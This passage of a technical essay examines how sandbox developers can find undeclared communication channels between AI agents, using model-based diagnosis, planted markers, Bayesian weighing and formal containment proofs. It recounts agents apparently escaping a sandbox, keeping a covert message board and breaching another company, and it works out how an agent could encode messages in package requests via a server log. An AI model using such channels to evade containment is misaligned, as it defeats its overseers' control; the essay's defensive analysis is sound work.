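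To apply this to the two agents, the developer again replaces B with a script. The script requests everything it can find on the server and prints what it receives. A network recorder copies everything the server sends to B. According to the developer's description, the components behave as follows when they are normal:

- the server sends B only the packages that B requests;
- container B gives the script only its own files and the server's replies;
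- the recorder copies those replies accurately.

The script prints a list of container A's requests, and the recorder's copy contains the same list. If the server and container B were both normal, the script could not have obtained the list, so {server, container B} is a conflict set. If the server and the recorder were both normal, the copy could not contain the list, so {server, recorder} is another conflict set. Container A is in neither set, because the other components should have kept its requests from container B, whatever A did.

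There are two minimal hitting sets, {server} and {container B, recorder}, so either the server is broken or container B and the recorder both are. The second diagnosis is minimal despite having two members because neither fault alone would explain the unexpected behaviour. Most developers would check the server first.

Reiter's example is a circuit of five logic gates that adds three binary digits. Given 1, 0 and 1, it gets both digits of the answer wrong. Both errors could come from a fault in one gate that feeds both outputs, or from faults in a second gate and either of two others. The inputs and outputs fit all of these diagnoses, so somebody has to measure a value inside the circuit to find the right one.

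The method requires checking whether a set of statements contains a contradiction. No procedure can always decide this for descriptions in ordinary first-order logic, although it is possible for circuits like the adder. Greiner, Smith and Wilkerson later found that Reiter's original algorithm could miss some diagnoses, and published a corrected version.

### When the connection is missing from the model

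Suppose the developer now tests the server by fetching a thousand packages, and it delivers every one correctly. Container B and the recorder pass their tests too. If the developer adds these results to the observations, all three components must be normal, but the conflict sets rule that out. Reiter showed that a diagnosis exists only if the description and the observations are consistent with each other. Here they are not, so there is no diagnosis.

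The log caused the unexpected behaviour, but the description omits it. The method could therefore attribute the behaviour only to other components, which were working as their makers intended, until tests ruled them out. In this case, the first diagnosis did at least identify the right machine, but a developer who responded by installing a fresh copy of the server would have installed another log with it.

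In *Diagnosis with Incomplete Models*, Kuhn and de Kleer work through the same failure in a circuit with two and-gates followed by an inverter, which turns 1 into 0 and 0 into 1. The circuit goes wrong only when the first and-gate and the inverter operate together. This could happen if each passes on its signal late but within its specification, and the delays add up. With every input at 1, the output should be 0 but is 1, and any of the three gates could be at fault. The tests then rule out the gates one by one until no diagnosis remains.

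Kuhn and de Kleer warn that a diagnostic program may not report the contradiction and may instead wrongly diagnose an intermittent fault in a working component. They mention cars that can diagnose a failed headlight bulb but not a broken cable, because cables break so rarely that the designers left them out of the model. Sandbox developers can make the same mistake when they blame an odd result on an unreliable server. They should first check whether the supposed fault occurs at random or only when another agent is active.

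Hamscher and Davis (1987), in *Issues in Model Based Troubleshooting*, noted that most diagnostic programs assumed, among other things, that the device had no hidden state and that the description of its interactions was complete and correct. Almost twenty years later, de Kleer (2006), in *Modeling when connections are the problem*, found that most methods for digital systems still treated components as pure functions of their inputs, with no memory, and assumed that wires could not fail. The server's log violates the assumption about memory, and B's access to the log violates the one about interactions.

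### Relaxing the assumptions in order

One way to deal with a missing connection is to plan for it. *Diagnosis via Causal Reasoning* (Davis, 1983) describes a program that finds faults in digital electronics by starting from the paths through which one component can affect another. These paths include wires, heat and bridges, which are stray connections such as a splash of solder between two neighbouring pins. The program can't diagnose faults that depend on a path it leaves out, but if it considers every conceivable path, it can attribute almost any fault to almost any component.

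Davis therefore had the program begin with very few paths and allow more only when it reached a contradiction. He offered this order as a plausible guess:

1. a local failure, such as a wire stuck at one value
2. a bridge
3. a signal travelling in an unexpected direction
4. several failures at once
5. a timing error
6. an assembly error
7. a design error

The following year, in *Diagnostic Reasoning Based on Structure and Behavior* (1984), he called the general strategy the "progressive relaxation of underlying assumptions".

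In the 1983 paper, the program diagnoses a circuit that adds two six-bit numbers. The circuit gave 36 instead of 40 for 21 + 19. If a single component had failed, it had to be one of three. A second test, 1 + 19, gave 4 instead of 20, and only two components could have caused that error alone. Neither was among the first three, so no single failure could explain both results.

The program then dropped the assumption that the circuit diagram was correct and looked for a bridge. In this type of circuit, if two outputs are bridged and one of them should be 0, both become 0. The program therefore looked for a pair of components in which one gave a wrong 0 in the first test, the other gave a wrong 0 in the second, and each gave a correct 0 when its partner was wrong. Two pairs matched, but neither had adjacent pins on the board. At a finer level of detail, four pairs matched, and two had adjacent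 pins. Davis devised two more tests by hand, which ruled out one bridge and confirmed the other.

The bridge was hard to find because it joined two points that were neighbours on the board but far apart in the circuit diagram. Davis concluded that which points count as adjacent depends on the kind of path between them, and that a fault is easiest to find in a representation that puts its two ends close together. He thought the idea might also apply to software, where unintended side effects resemble bridges.

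Two containers with no link between them in a network diagram may run on the same processor, and agents in OpenAI's escape tests communicated through a shared processor. In the epidemic model, two people who never met were next to each other in the order in which the program drew its random numbers. After ruling out a single failure, a developer could check in turn the services that both agents use, the host computer they share, and any storage or credentials that survive from earlier runs. It helps to draw a separate diagram for each, showing what is next to what.

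Davis's search order may need changing for sandboxes. Checking for design errors last is reasonable for a machine whose type has worked before, but nobody has shown that a new sandbox's design works. OpenAI's agents built their message board without any component failing, so someone searching in that order would have found the cause last.

### Interactions that nobody has listed

Davis's program needed information about which pins were adjacent. Böttcher (1995), in *No Faults in Structure?*, generalised his approach by introducing a notion of neighbouring components. But according to Kuhn and de Kleer, her method also depends on information about which components are close together in space. Preist and Welham (1990) proposed including every possible unintended interaction in the model, which requires somebody to list them all.

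Such a list can become very long. In the 2007 version of his paper on connections, de Kleer points out that methods which model connections usually allow for one that breaks, but not for two that join, as in a leak or a short circuit. He explains that allowing for joined connections can make the number of possible failures grow exponentially with the number of connections, and requires a far more detailed model.

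Kuhn and de Kleer tried to work without any list. Their method allows a group of components to be abnormal together even when every component and smaller group within it is normal. After tests have found no fault in any of the three gates individually, the method can still consider a fault that involves the first and-gate and the inverter together. It also records which components each observation involves, because a test of one gate alone is not evidence against a fault that requires two.

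The method covers two kinds of hidden interaction. In one, known components affect each other through a component that is missing from the model, such as the log. In the other, the model includes every component, but two of them behave unexpectedly in combination. Kuhn and de Kleer give the example of the Mars Polar Lander. Most likely, a touch sensor's signal spiked when one of the lander's legs deployed, and the software registered the spike as a landing and shut off the engines about 40 metres above the surface.

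The drawback of this generality is that the number of possible groups grows quickly. Three components form seven groups, counting single components, but 20 form more than a million. The diagnosis also identifies only the group. If a developer learns that the server and the two containers misbehave only in combination, somebody still has to find the log. But that search is much smaller than one through the whole sandbox, and the developer didn't have to suspect a log beforehand.

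### Planting a marker

A developer can also test directly whether information gets from A to B, without knowing what route it takes. The developer generates a random six-digit number as a marker, tells only A to fetch a package with that number in its name, and searches everything B writes for the number. Finding the marker shows that a particular piece of information got through, so coincidence is easier to rule out than with a paired-run test, which can reveal any kind of influence.

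If the number turns up in B's output, the developer can use Bayes' rule to weigh the explanations. The prior is the probability of an explanation before the test, and the likelihood is the probability of seeing the number if that explanation is true. The developer multiplies the two for each explanation, then divides each product by the sum of all the products to get that explanation's probability after the test. The figures below are illustrative and assume that the developer has reread the specification and confirmed B's output in an independent record, which leaves three explanations.

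| Explanation | Prior | Likelihood | Product | After the test | After the test, if the list omits the channel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declared capability | 0.88 | 10⁻⁶ | 0.00000088 | 0.01% | 0.9% |
| Component failure | 0.10 | 10⁻³ | 0.0001 | 1.0% | 99.1% |
| Undeclared channel | 0.02 | 0.5 | 0.01 | 99.0% | not considered |

The first likelihood is the chance of guessing a six-digit number in one attempt. The second allows for a broken server that occasionally mixes up its replies. The third is only 0.5 because B might never use the channel, or might use what it learned without repeating the number.

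The evidence raises the undeclared channel from the least likely explanation to a near certainty. If the developer had left it off the list, the same evidence would have made a component failure look about 99% certain, because Bayes' rule divides all the probability among the listed explanations, however badly they fit. This is the same mistake as blaming a working server, but the high percentage makes it more convincing.

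The final division in the calculation hides a warning sign, which is a low overall probability of seeing the marker. That probability was about 1% with all three explanations on the list, but about one in 10,000 with only two. When the list as a whole makes an observation that unlikely, the developer should question whether the list is complete before trusting the percentages. It also helps to reserve some probability for an explanation nobody has thought of, although its likelihood can only be a guess.

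The 99% is also sensitive to the other figures. If a broken server mixed up its replies in one case out of 20, the probability of an undeclared channel would be only 67%. Suppose instead that the developer had not checked the record of B's output, and that there was a 0.5% chance of a recording fault that would copy the marker into that record half the time. The probability of that fault would then be about 20%, and that of the channel 79%.

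Failing to find a marker is much weaker evidence than finding one. If the marker does not appear, the probability of a channel falls only from 2% to about 1%, because half of such channels would not have shown it. Further markers lower the probability more only if each has an independent chance of getting through. If B never reads the log, for example, none will get through, however many are planted.

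Distinctive data can work as a marker even if nobody planted it. The day after Hugging Face disclosed its break-in, OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to find out whether its own data had been affected. Three days later, matching credentials linked the break-in to OpenAI's own agents. Hugging Face's investigators had also found the network name of OpenAI's package server and the outside storage account the agents had used, so the matches were very unlikely to be coincidental.

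### How fitting a parameter can hide a missing part

Some divergences appear only as a number that is slightly off, and it is tempting to correct the number by adjusting a parameter. Marc Kennedy and Anthony O'Hagan dealt with this problem in *Bayesian Calibration of Computer Models* (2001), which is about fitting simulators to measurements. In simplified form, their equation is

y(x) = η(x, θ) + δ(x) + ε,

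where y(x) is a measurement under conditions x, η is the simulator's output with the parameter θ, and ε is random measurement error. The discrepancy term δ is the error that remains even with the right value of θ, because the simulator leaves something out. Kennedy and O'Hagan treat δ as an unknown function and estimate it together with θ.

Suppose the package server needs one second per megabyte to deliver a package, plus half a second to write to its log. The developer does not know about the log and models the delay as θ seconds per megabyte. If all the test packages are 2 megabytes, each takes 2.5 seconds, and θ = 1.25 fits perfectly, so a detector for unexpected delays will find nothing. The error shows only when the size changes. For a package of 10 megabytes, the model predicts 12.5 seconds, but delivery takes 10.5.

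Adding a discrepancy term does not solve this by itself. For the 2-megabyte packages, θ = 1.25 with no discrepancy fits exactly as well as θ = 1 with a discrepancy of half a second. Jenný Brynjarsdóttir and O'Hagan studied the problem in *Learning about Physical Parameters* (2014), using a simple machine and a model of it that ignored losses such as friction. When they fitted the machine's efficiency without a discrepancy term, they got the wrong value, and more data narrowed the uncertainty around that wrong value. Including the term gave a good estimate only when they also supplied realistic information about the form of the discrepancy.

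A model that fits well after adjustment is weak evidence that nothing is missing. To check for a missing component, the developer can vary the package size or measure θ independently. If a direct test of the network gives one second per megabyte, the fitted value of 1.25 is a sign of an unknown component.

### What OpenAI could have concluded at the time

OpenAI's early signals show that a correct diagnosis can be incomplete. The staff who responded in late June already knew about the message board, so they did not have to infer an undeclared channel. The July finding that agents had administrator control of the server was true and called for the repairs that followed, but it did not explain the messages, which required only ordinary credentials. Anyone with both findings could have seen at the time that there were two faults, and could have asked whether one run could still leave something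 for another after the repairs. Testers might have found out by planting a marker, but only if they had tried the new route that agents found on 8 July. Other conclusions do depend on hindsight. On 8 May an agent with an impossible task accidentally left a file on the server, and nobody could have been expected to recognise this as the start of a message board. Nor did the June signals show that agents would break into another company. OpenAI prefaces its admission about the early signals with the words "with the benefit of hindsight". This seems too generous for the June alert, since the responders had identified the channel and lacked only knowledge of how agents would use it.

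## Formal proof and the assumption that the model is complete

A formal proof can cover cases that no finite test suite reaches. A turnstile that opens for everybody starting with the 1,001st input passes every test of 1,000 inputs or fewer, but an attempt to prove its program correct would fail because the program contains the counter. A proof about a sandbox shows that the modelled system satisfies a stated property for every input in the model. It cannot show that the model includes everything that matters in the actual system, so a developer who relies on the proof has to justify that assumption in some other way.

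### Containment verification

*Containment Verification* (Moon and Varshney, 2026) uses formal proof to verify an AI agent's framework, the ordinary software that receives the AI model's output and carries out its actions. The paper does not try to prove anything about the model itself.

The framework accepts only typed actions, which are values of a few fixed forms, such as "read this file" or "call this tool". The proof treats the AI as an oracle that may return any action of the right type. Moon and Varshney write this oracle in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in proof checker, as a procedure with no body. The proof can rely only on the type of the procedure's result, so it has to work for every sequence of actions, including any that a more capable or more hostile AI might choose.

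The proof compares two machines that receive the same actions. The abstract machine describes safe behaviour, and the concrete machine describes how the framework operates. In each step, a machine in state s receives an action a, produces an event e and moves to a state s′. The event represents an effect on the outside world, or no effect if the framework refuses the action. A policy Π(s, a, e, s′) determines whether the step is acceptable.

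A relation R pairs states of the two machines, and a relation Q pairs their events. The concrete machine refines the abstract one if three conditions hold:

1. R pairs the two starting states.
2. Whenever R pairs two states and the concrete machine can take a step from its state, the abstract machine can take a step with the same action. Q pairs the two events, and R pairs the two new states.
3. If the abstract step satisfies the abstract policy, the matching concrete step satisfies the concrete policy.

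The theorem is that if the abstract machine obeys its policy for every sequence of actions, and the concrete machine refines it, then the concrete machine obeys its own policy at every step, whatever the AI does. The proof constructs, for any run of the concrete machine, an abstract run with the same actions. The starting states form a pair, so by the second condition, some abstract step matches the first concrete step. The new states also form a pair, so the same argument applies to each later step. Every step of the abstract run is safe, and by the third condition, so is every step of the concrete run.

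Moon and Varshney used this method to verify PocketFlow, a minimal framework for AI agents with four forms of action. The policy lets an agent read files only in its workspace, call only tools on an approved list and take no more than a set number of steps.

### Effect exclusivity

The theorem concerns the events of the concrete machine. To apply it to a running system, Moon and Varshney must also assume that every externally visible effect available to the agent passes through the framework's typed actions and is represented by an event in the model. They call this assumption effect exclusivity.

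Let X be the set of effects the agent can actually have, and E the set of effects that pass through the typed actions and that the modelled events represent. Effect exclusivity is then

X ⊆ E.

The proof shows that everything in E obeys the policy. Dafny cannot check whether X has any other members, because it cannot examine the actual system. Effect exclusivity is therefore the assumption that the model is complete, at least for the agent's effects on the outside world. The assumption is false if the sandbox has even one undeclared channel out.

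Moon and Varshney state that their guarantee does not cover direct access to files or the network, bugs in the operating system, or hardware faults. They recommend running the verified framework inside an ordinary sandbox to limit the damage from such problems, but that sandbox usually has no proof of its own. They cite Copy Fail, a Linux kernel flaw that let programs gain extra privileges and went unnoticed for nearly a decade before its disclosure in April 2026.

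### A shared log outside the modelled events

Suppose the developer of the two-agent sandbox verifies the framework for agents A and B. Each agent can only fetch a package from an approved list of 1,024 or open a page on the package server. In the model, the server's pages never change. The proof succeeds, and neither agent can fetch an unapproved package, however clever it is.

On the actual server, one of the pages is the log, and the server adds a line to it whenever A fetches a package. This is an effect outside A's container, and no event in the model represents it. A used a permitted action, so the effect passed through the interface, but the second half of effect exclusivity is false. The theorem still holds for the model, but the model doesn't describe the server accurately.

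A can now send B a message through its choice of packages, with every request complying with the policy. With 1,024 names to choose from, each request can carry 10 bits, so 112 requests are enough for a 160-character note.

If the developer adds the log to the model, they can use the proof to find the channel. The policy can forbid either agent from changing anything that affects what the other sees. Fetching a package now breaks this rule, so Dafny rejects the proof. But someone first has to know or suspect that the server keeps a log.

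The guarantee also depends on the framework offering few actions. Moon and Varshney point out that a general command shell undermines it, because the agent can then do anything the shell can do. An interface limited to fetching approved packages would have stopped OpenAI's agents from storing notes on the package server, but it might not have kept them from seeing what other agents had installed.

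### Proofs of the wrong property

A proof can also succeed because the stated property is too weak. Moon and Varshney encountered this problem when using AI models to write specifications and proofs, which are slow to write by hand. They had one model write the safety property without seeing the program's code, so that the specification wouldn't just redescribe the program. They then ran three automatic checks on the result, such as confirming that Dafny rejected a deliberately weakened proof.

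They repeated the work with a model that had access to the code. One of their test agents looked up documents and was supposed to open only those on an approved list. The template for the safety property had a field for tool calls but none for documents. The model without access to the code treated documents as tools, so the rule about approved tools covered them. The model with access correctly distinguished documents from tools and left the list of tool calls empty. Dafny then proved that every tool call on the list was approved, which was true because the list was empty. This version passed all three checks, although its safety property did not restrict which documents the agent could open.

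A rule can be too weak even when its lists are not empty. In PocketFlow's published proof, the file rule requires each recorded path to start with the workspace path. If the rule only compares text, "/workspace/../private" satisfies it, even though ".." means the folder above and the path leads out of the workspace. The framework would have to resolve each path to its actual location before comparing it.

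### What the seL4 proof covered

One of the strongest proofs of isolation is for seL4, a microkernel, which is a small operating-system core that leaves most services to ordinary programs. In *seL4* (2013), Murray, Matichuk and colleagues proved that it can stop programs in separate partitions from passing information to one another except along declared routes, a property that is a variant of noninterference. The proof applies to the kernel's actual 8,830 lines of C code, and a proof checker verified every step. It took about 51 person-months and relied on an earlier proof, which had taken about 25 person-years, that the code meets its specification.

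Work on the proof uncovered many channels, some of which surprised people who had worked with seL4 for years. For example, the kernel deletes an object when the last permission to use it disappears, so when a program gives up its permission, the result depends on whether a program in another partition still has one. Murray and colleagues dealt with this by assuming that the initial configuration includes a spare copy of each such permission, which no program can delete. They then had to prove that the spare copies closed the channel.

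The proof assumes that the compiler, the start-up code, 450 lines of assembly code and the hardware are correct. It also assumes that devices cannot access memory directly and that programs have no source of information outside the model. Murray and colleagues describe a hidden component that could violate these assumptions unnoticed. Suppose somebody adapts seL4 to a processor with extra registers, which are small stores for data, and the kernel neither reads nor clears them when it switches partitions. One partition could leave data there for the next, and the proof might still succeed.

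The largest exclusion is timing, which the formal model does not represent in any detail. Murray and colleagues say that seL4 certainly has timing channels through shared caches and devices. A program can also run past the end of its time slice by calling the kernel just before the slice ends, which delays the next partition. They argue that nobody can fully eliminate such channels on ordinary modern hardware, and that developers can at best reduce how much information the channels carry.

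### A processor model without the cache

In January 2018 researchers disclosed Spectre and Meltdown, two families of flaws that affected most modern processors. According to the processor's official description, discarded instructions have no effect, but they leave traces in the cache, and both attacks relied on those traces. Meltdown let ordinary programs read the operating system's memory on many Intel processors.

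The engineers who built these processors knew about the caches but left them out of the description because a cache was supposed to affect only a program's speed, never its results. A proof based on that description could be free of errors while the real processor leaked the data it was meant to protect. Rechecking the proof would not have helped, because the missing state was in the hardware. The seL4 proof had at least excluded timing explicitly, so anyone who read its assumptions knew it did not rule out leaks of this kind.

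Later work on seL4 has tried to bring timing into the proof. Ge (2018), in *Time Protection*, argues that an operating system should protect time as well as memory, and describes a version of seL4 that does so. Its partitions can use separate copies of the kernel, and the system takes protective steps whenever it switches between copies. *Can We Prove Time Protection?* (2019) examines how to prove that such a design works, which would depend on the hardware satisfying a contract. *Proving the Absence of Microarchitectural Timing Channels* (2023) builds on the existing information-flow proofs and gives each partition a fixed time slice.

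Rather than exclude timing, this work assumes that the processor obeys a written contract. That is an improvement, because testers can use the paired-run tests described earlier to look for violations of the contract.

### Bugs in verified systems

Pedro Fonseca and colleagues found 16 bugs in three distributed systems with machine-checked proofs, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar (*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, 2017). All 16 were in parts that the proofs assumed were correct. Eleven were in the unverified code that connects the verified part to the network and the disk, three were in the specifications, and two were in the verification tools. They found none in the verified protocols, although protocol bugs are common in unverified systems.

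*Mechanized Foundations of Structural Governance* (2026) reports a similar problem in a system that controls what AI agents may do and has machine-checked proofs. The researchers generated random requests and compared the running program with the specification. On the 188th request, the specification allowed a command and the program refused it. One part of the program called the required permission "compute.exec", but the list of permissions in another part had no such entry. Each part worked correctly on its own. This fault erred on the safe side by blocking something the agent was entitled to do, but a mismatch of names could also grant a permission by mistake.

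Specifications remain a common source of trouble. CERN, the particle physics laboratory, formally verifies programs for industrial controllers. *Formal Verification of PLCs as a Service* (2025) reports that the most common discrepancy is an incomplete requirement, where the program does what the engineers expect but the formal requirement doesn't express that expectation correctly. Some specifications also omit the exact software in use or what should happen if hardware fails.

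The tools are programs too, and they have bugs. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) describes how testers found fifty bugs in Frama-C, a tool for analysing C programs, by feeding it automatically generated code. More recent tests found faults in commercial tools that hardware companies rely on to approve chip designs. *Lie to Me* (2026) reports 13 bugs in four sets of tools for zero-knowledge proofs, which let somebody prove a claim without revealing the data behind it. Seven of the bugs could make a tool accept a false claim. They show that software for checking proofs can approve something untrue, although zero-knowledge proofs are not proofs about a system's behaviour.

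Attempting a proof can still be a very good way to find faults inside the model. *Comprehensive Formal Verification of Observational Correctness for the CHERIoT-Ibex Processor* (2025) reports that verifying a single processor design revealed around 30 bugs, including exploitable ones. Many of the more interesting bugs were unlikely to appear unless several instructions interacted.

### Whether a world model can support a guarantee

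Some researchers want to extend such proofs from software to an AI system's effects on the world. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes combining three parts: a world model that describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect its surroundings, a safety specification that states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that produces either a proof that the AI meets the specification or an upper limit on the probability that it doesn't. The paper's definition requires the world model to cover all potential future effects relevant to the specification, which is effect exclusivity on a much larger scale.

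Where possible, they want the model to be conservative, meaning that it allows at least everything the real system can do. They do not expect it to be exact. Every real trace is then also a trace of the model, so if no trace of the model breaks a safety rule, no real trace does either. For parts that are hard to predict, such as people, the model can allow a range of behaviour, and the proof has to hold for all of it.

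In the two-agent sandbox, the developer can apply this approach by assuming that the package server may reveal anything it has ever received to anyone who contacts it, rather than modelling the server as an unchanging stock of packages. This assumption covers the log even if nobody knows that the log exists. The developer will then be unable to prove that the agents are isolated, which is the correct result. If each agent has its own server and nothing else connects them in the model, the proof succeeds. But a conservative model of the servers still omits a processor that both containers share, unless somebody thinks to include it.

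Dalrymple and colleagues also want the model to include its own uncertainty. In their simplest example, a proof covers n steps, and the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step. The real system then satisfies the specification with probability at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ.

For 1,000 steps, an ε of one in 1,000 gives only 37%, and the developer needs about one in 100,000 for 99%.

A value for ε is hard to justify. A developer could estimate it by comparing the model with the real system on many past steps, but an agent's steps are not a random sample, so it may reach states where the model is wrong far more often than past data suggest. The formula is valid only if ε is an upper limit whatever the agent does, and evidence for such a limit is almost as hard to obtain as evidence that the model is complete.

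Naomi Oreskes, Kristin Shrader-Frechette and Kenneth Belitz made the main objection in 1994, in *Verification, Validation, and Confirmation of Numerical Models in the Earth Sciences*. They argued that nobody can verify a model of a natural system, because such systems are open and a model of one always depends on conditions that people know only in part. Predictions that match observations do not prove the model true, since two errors may cancel out or a different model may fit equally well. They can confirm it to some degree, but never completely.

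Critics of guaranteed safety make the same point about physical systems that contain AI. Engineers estimate how often a bridge or a drone will fail, but they do not prove that it cannot. For the most serious threats from AI, a model would have to represent human bodies, minds or societies, and scientists are far from having such models or the measurements they need. Someone would also have to check that the running machine matches the one described in the proof. Hatfield-Dodds (2024), in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, takes a milder position. He likes formal verification and wants it used alongside other safety methods, but thinks many papers claim too much for it.

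Dalrymple and colleagues anticipated the objection that the world is too complex to model and gave three replies. The first is that a model can include its uncertainty, which leads back to the problem of justifying ε. The second is that an AI able to carry out complicated dangerous plans reliably would need an accurate picture of the world, so sufficiently accurate models must be possible. This does not follow as easily as they suggest, because a guarantee has to cover every route, not just the one a plan needs to work. The third is that every safety strategy depends on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. This seems correct, but it is a better reason to write the assumptions down than to call the result a guarantee.

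Supporters also reply that engineers can design systems that are easy to verify, rather than having to verify whatever already exists. This works best for a property of the system itself, such as never running two motors in opposite directions. It is much harder to prove that a program will never trigger an unknown fault in another program on the network, because the proof also needs a model of that other program. OpenAI's agents got out of their sandbox through such a fault in the package server.

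Two recent papers develop the opposing positions. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) argues that agents should learn models that verification tools can analyse. It cites research in which a learned model's error can be measured, and proposes that agents refine their models and detect deviations as they operate. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) argues that nobody can generally certify a model as complete in an open and changing world. Completeness depends on what the model omits, so reasoning inside the model cannot establish it. A more detailed model still omits something, and a model that is adequate today may be wrong after the next software update.

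Krentsel and colleagues allow an exception for bounded systems, giving the example of a circuit that adds two 8-bit numbers. The circuit has only 65,536 possible pairs of inputs, so a model can include them all, and a proof can establish whether the circuit always gives the right sum. Such a proof does not establish how long the circuit takes, how much power it uses or what it does when it overheats.

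A sandbox is somewhere between this circuit and the natural systems that Oreskes and colleagues had in mind. People designed it, and they can make it more like the circuit by removing network hardware, giving each agent its own services and allowing only a few actions. The critics' argument therefore has less force for a sandbox than for the outside world, but it still applies to the processor, the host computer and any shared server, because these are physical machines with behaviour that the model leaves out.

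### Turning assumptions into tests

Both sides want to check the model against the running system, so they agree more than their wording suggests. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026) explicitly divides the work for software written by AI agents. Verification can establish that a program meets its specification, people have to decide whether the specification expresses what they want, and evidence from operation is needed to correct the model of the environment.

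A proof helps with this empirical work by narrowing what testers have to check. Murray and colleagues say that after their proof, a security evaluation can focus on validating the assumptions, which they consider much simpler than establishing the whole property directly. The developer of the two-agent sandbox can list everything the proof assumes and give each assumption a test that could refute it.

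| Assumption in the proof | Test that could refute it |
|---|---|
| Every effect passes through the framework's actions | From inside a container, try to reach files, addresses and other programs without using the framework |
| An event in the model represents every effect | Perform each action once, record everything that changes on the server and the host, and look for changes the model does not predict |
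| The system starts in the modelled state | Compare the accounts, files and permissions with the declared configuration before the first action |
| The policy expresses what the developer wants | Submit actions that it should forbid, and check that each rule applies to at least one real action |
| The compiled program behaves like the verified one | Send both the same random actions and compare the results |
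| The proof checker is correct | Give it false claims, and recheck the proof with an independent program |
| The hardware matches its description | Run paired tests of the processor against a written contract |

The first two rows together make up effect exclusivity, and they are the hardest to test because they concern every effect, including those nobody has thought of. The developer can still divide "No effect bypasses the framework" into separate claims about the network, shared files and the host's processes, each of which a single observation can refute. Krentsel and colleagues classify both Anthropic's open connection and the route out of OpenAI's sandbox as gaps in the model, and they advise evaluators to treat isolation in particular as an assumption and verify it before an evaluation begins.

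When a test refutes an assumption, the developer can correct the model and run the proof again. In the two-agent sandbox, the second test would show that the server's log grows with every fetch. Once the model includes the log, the proof of isolation fails until the developer changes the design, for instance by hiding the log from both agents. The developer then lists and tests a new assumption, that neither agent can read the log by any other route.
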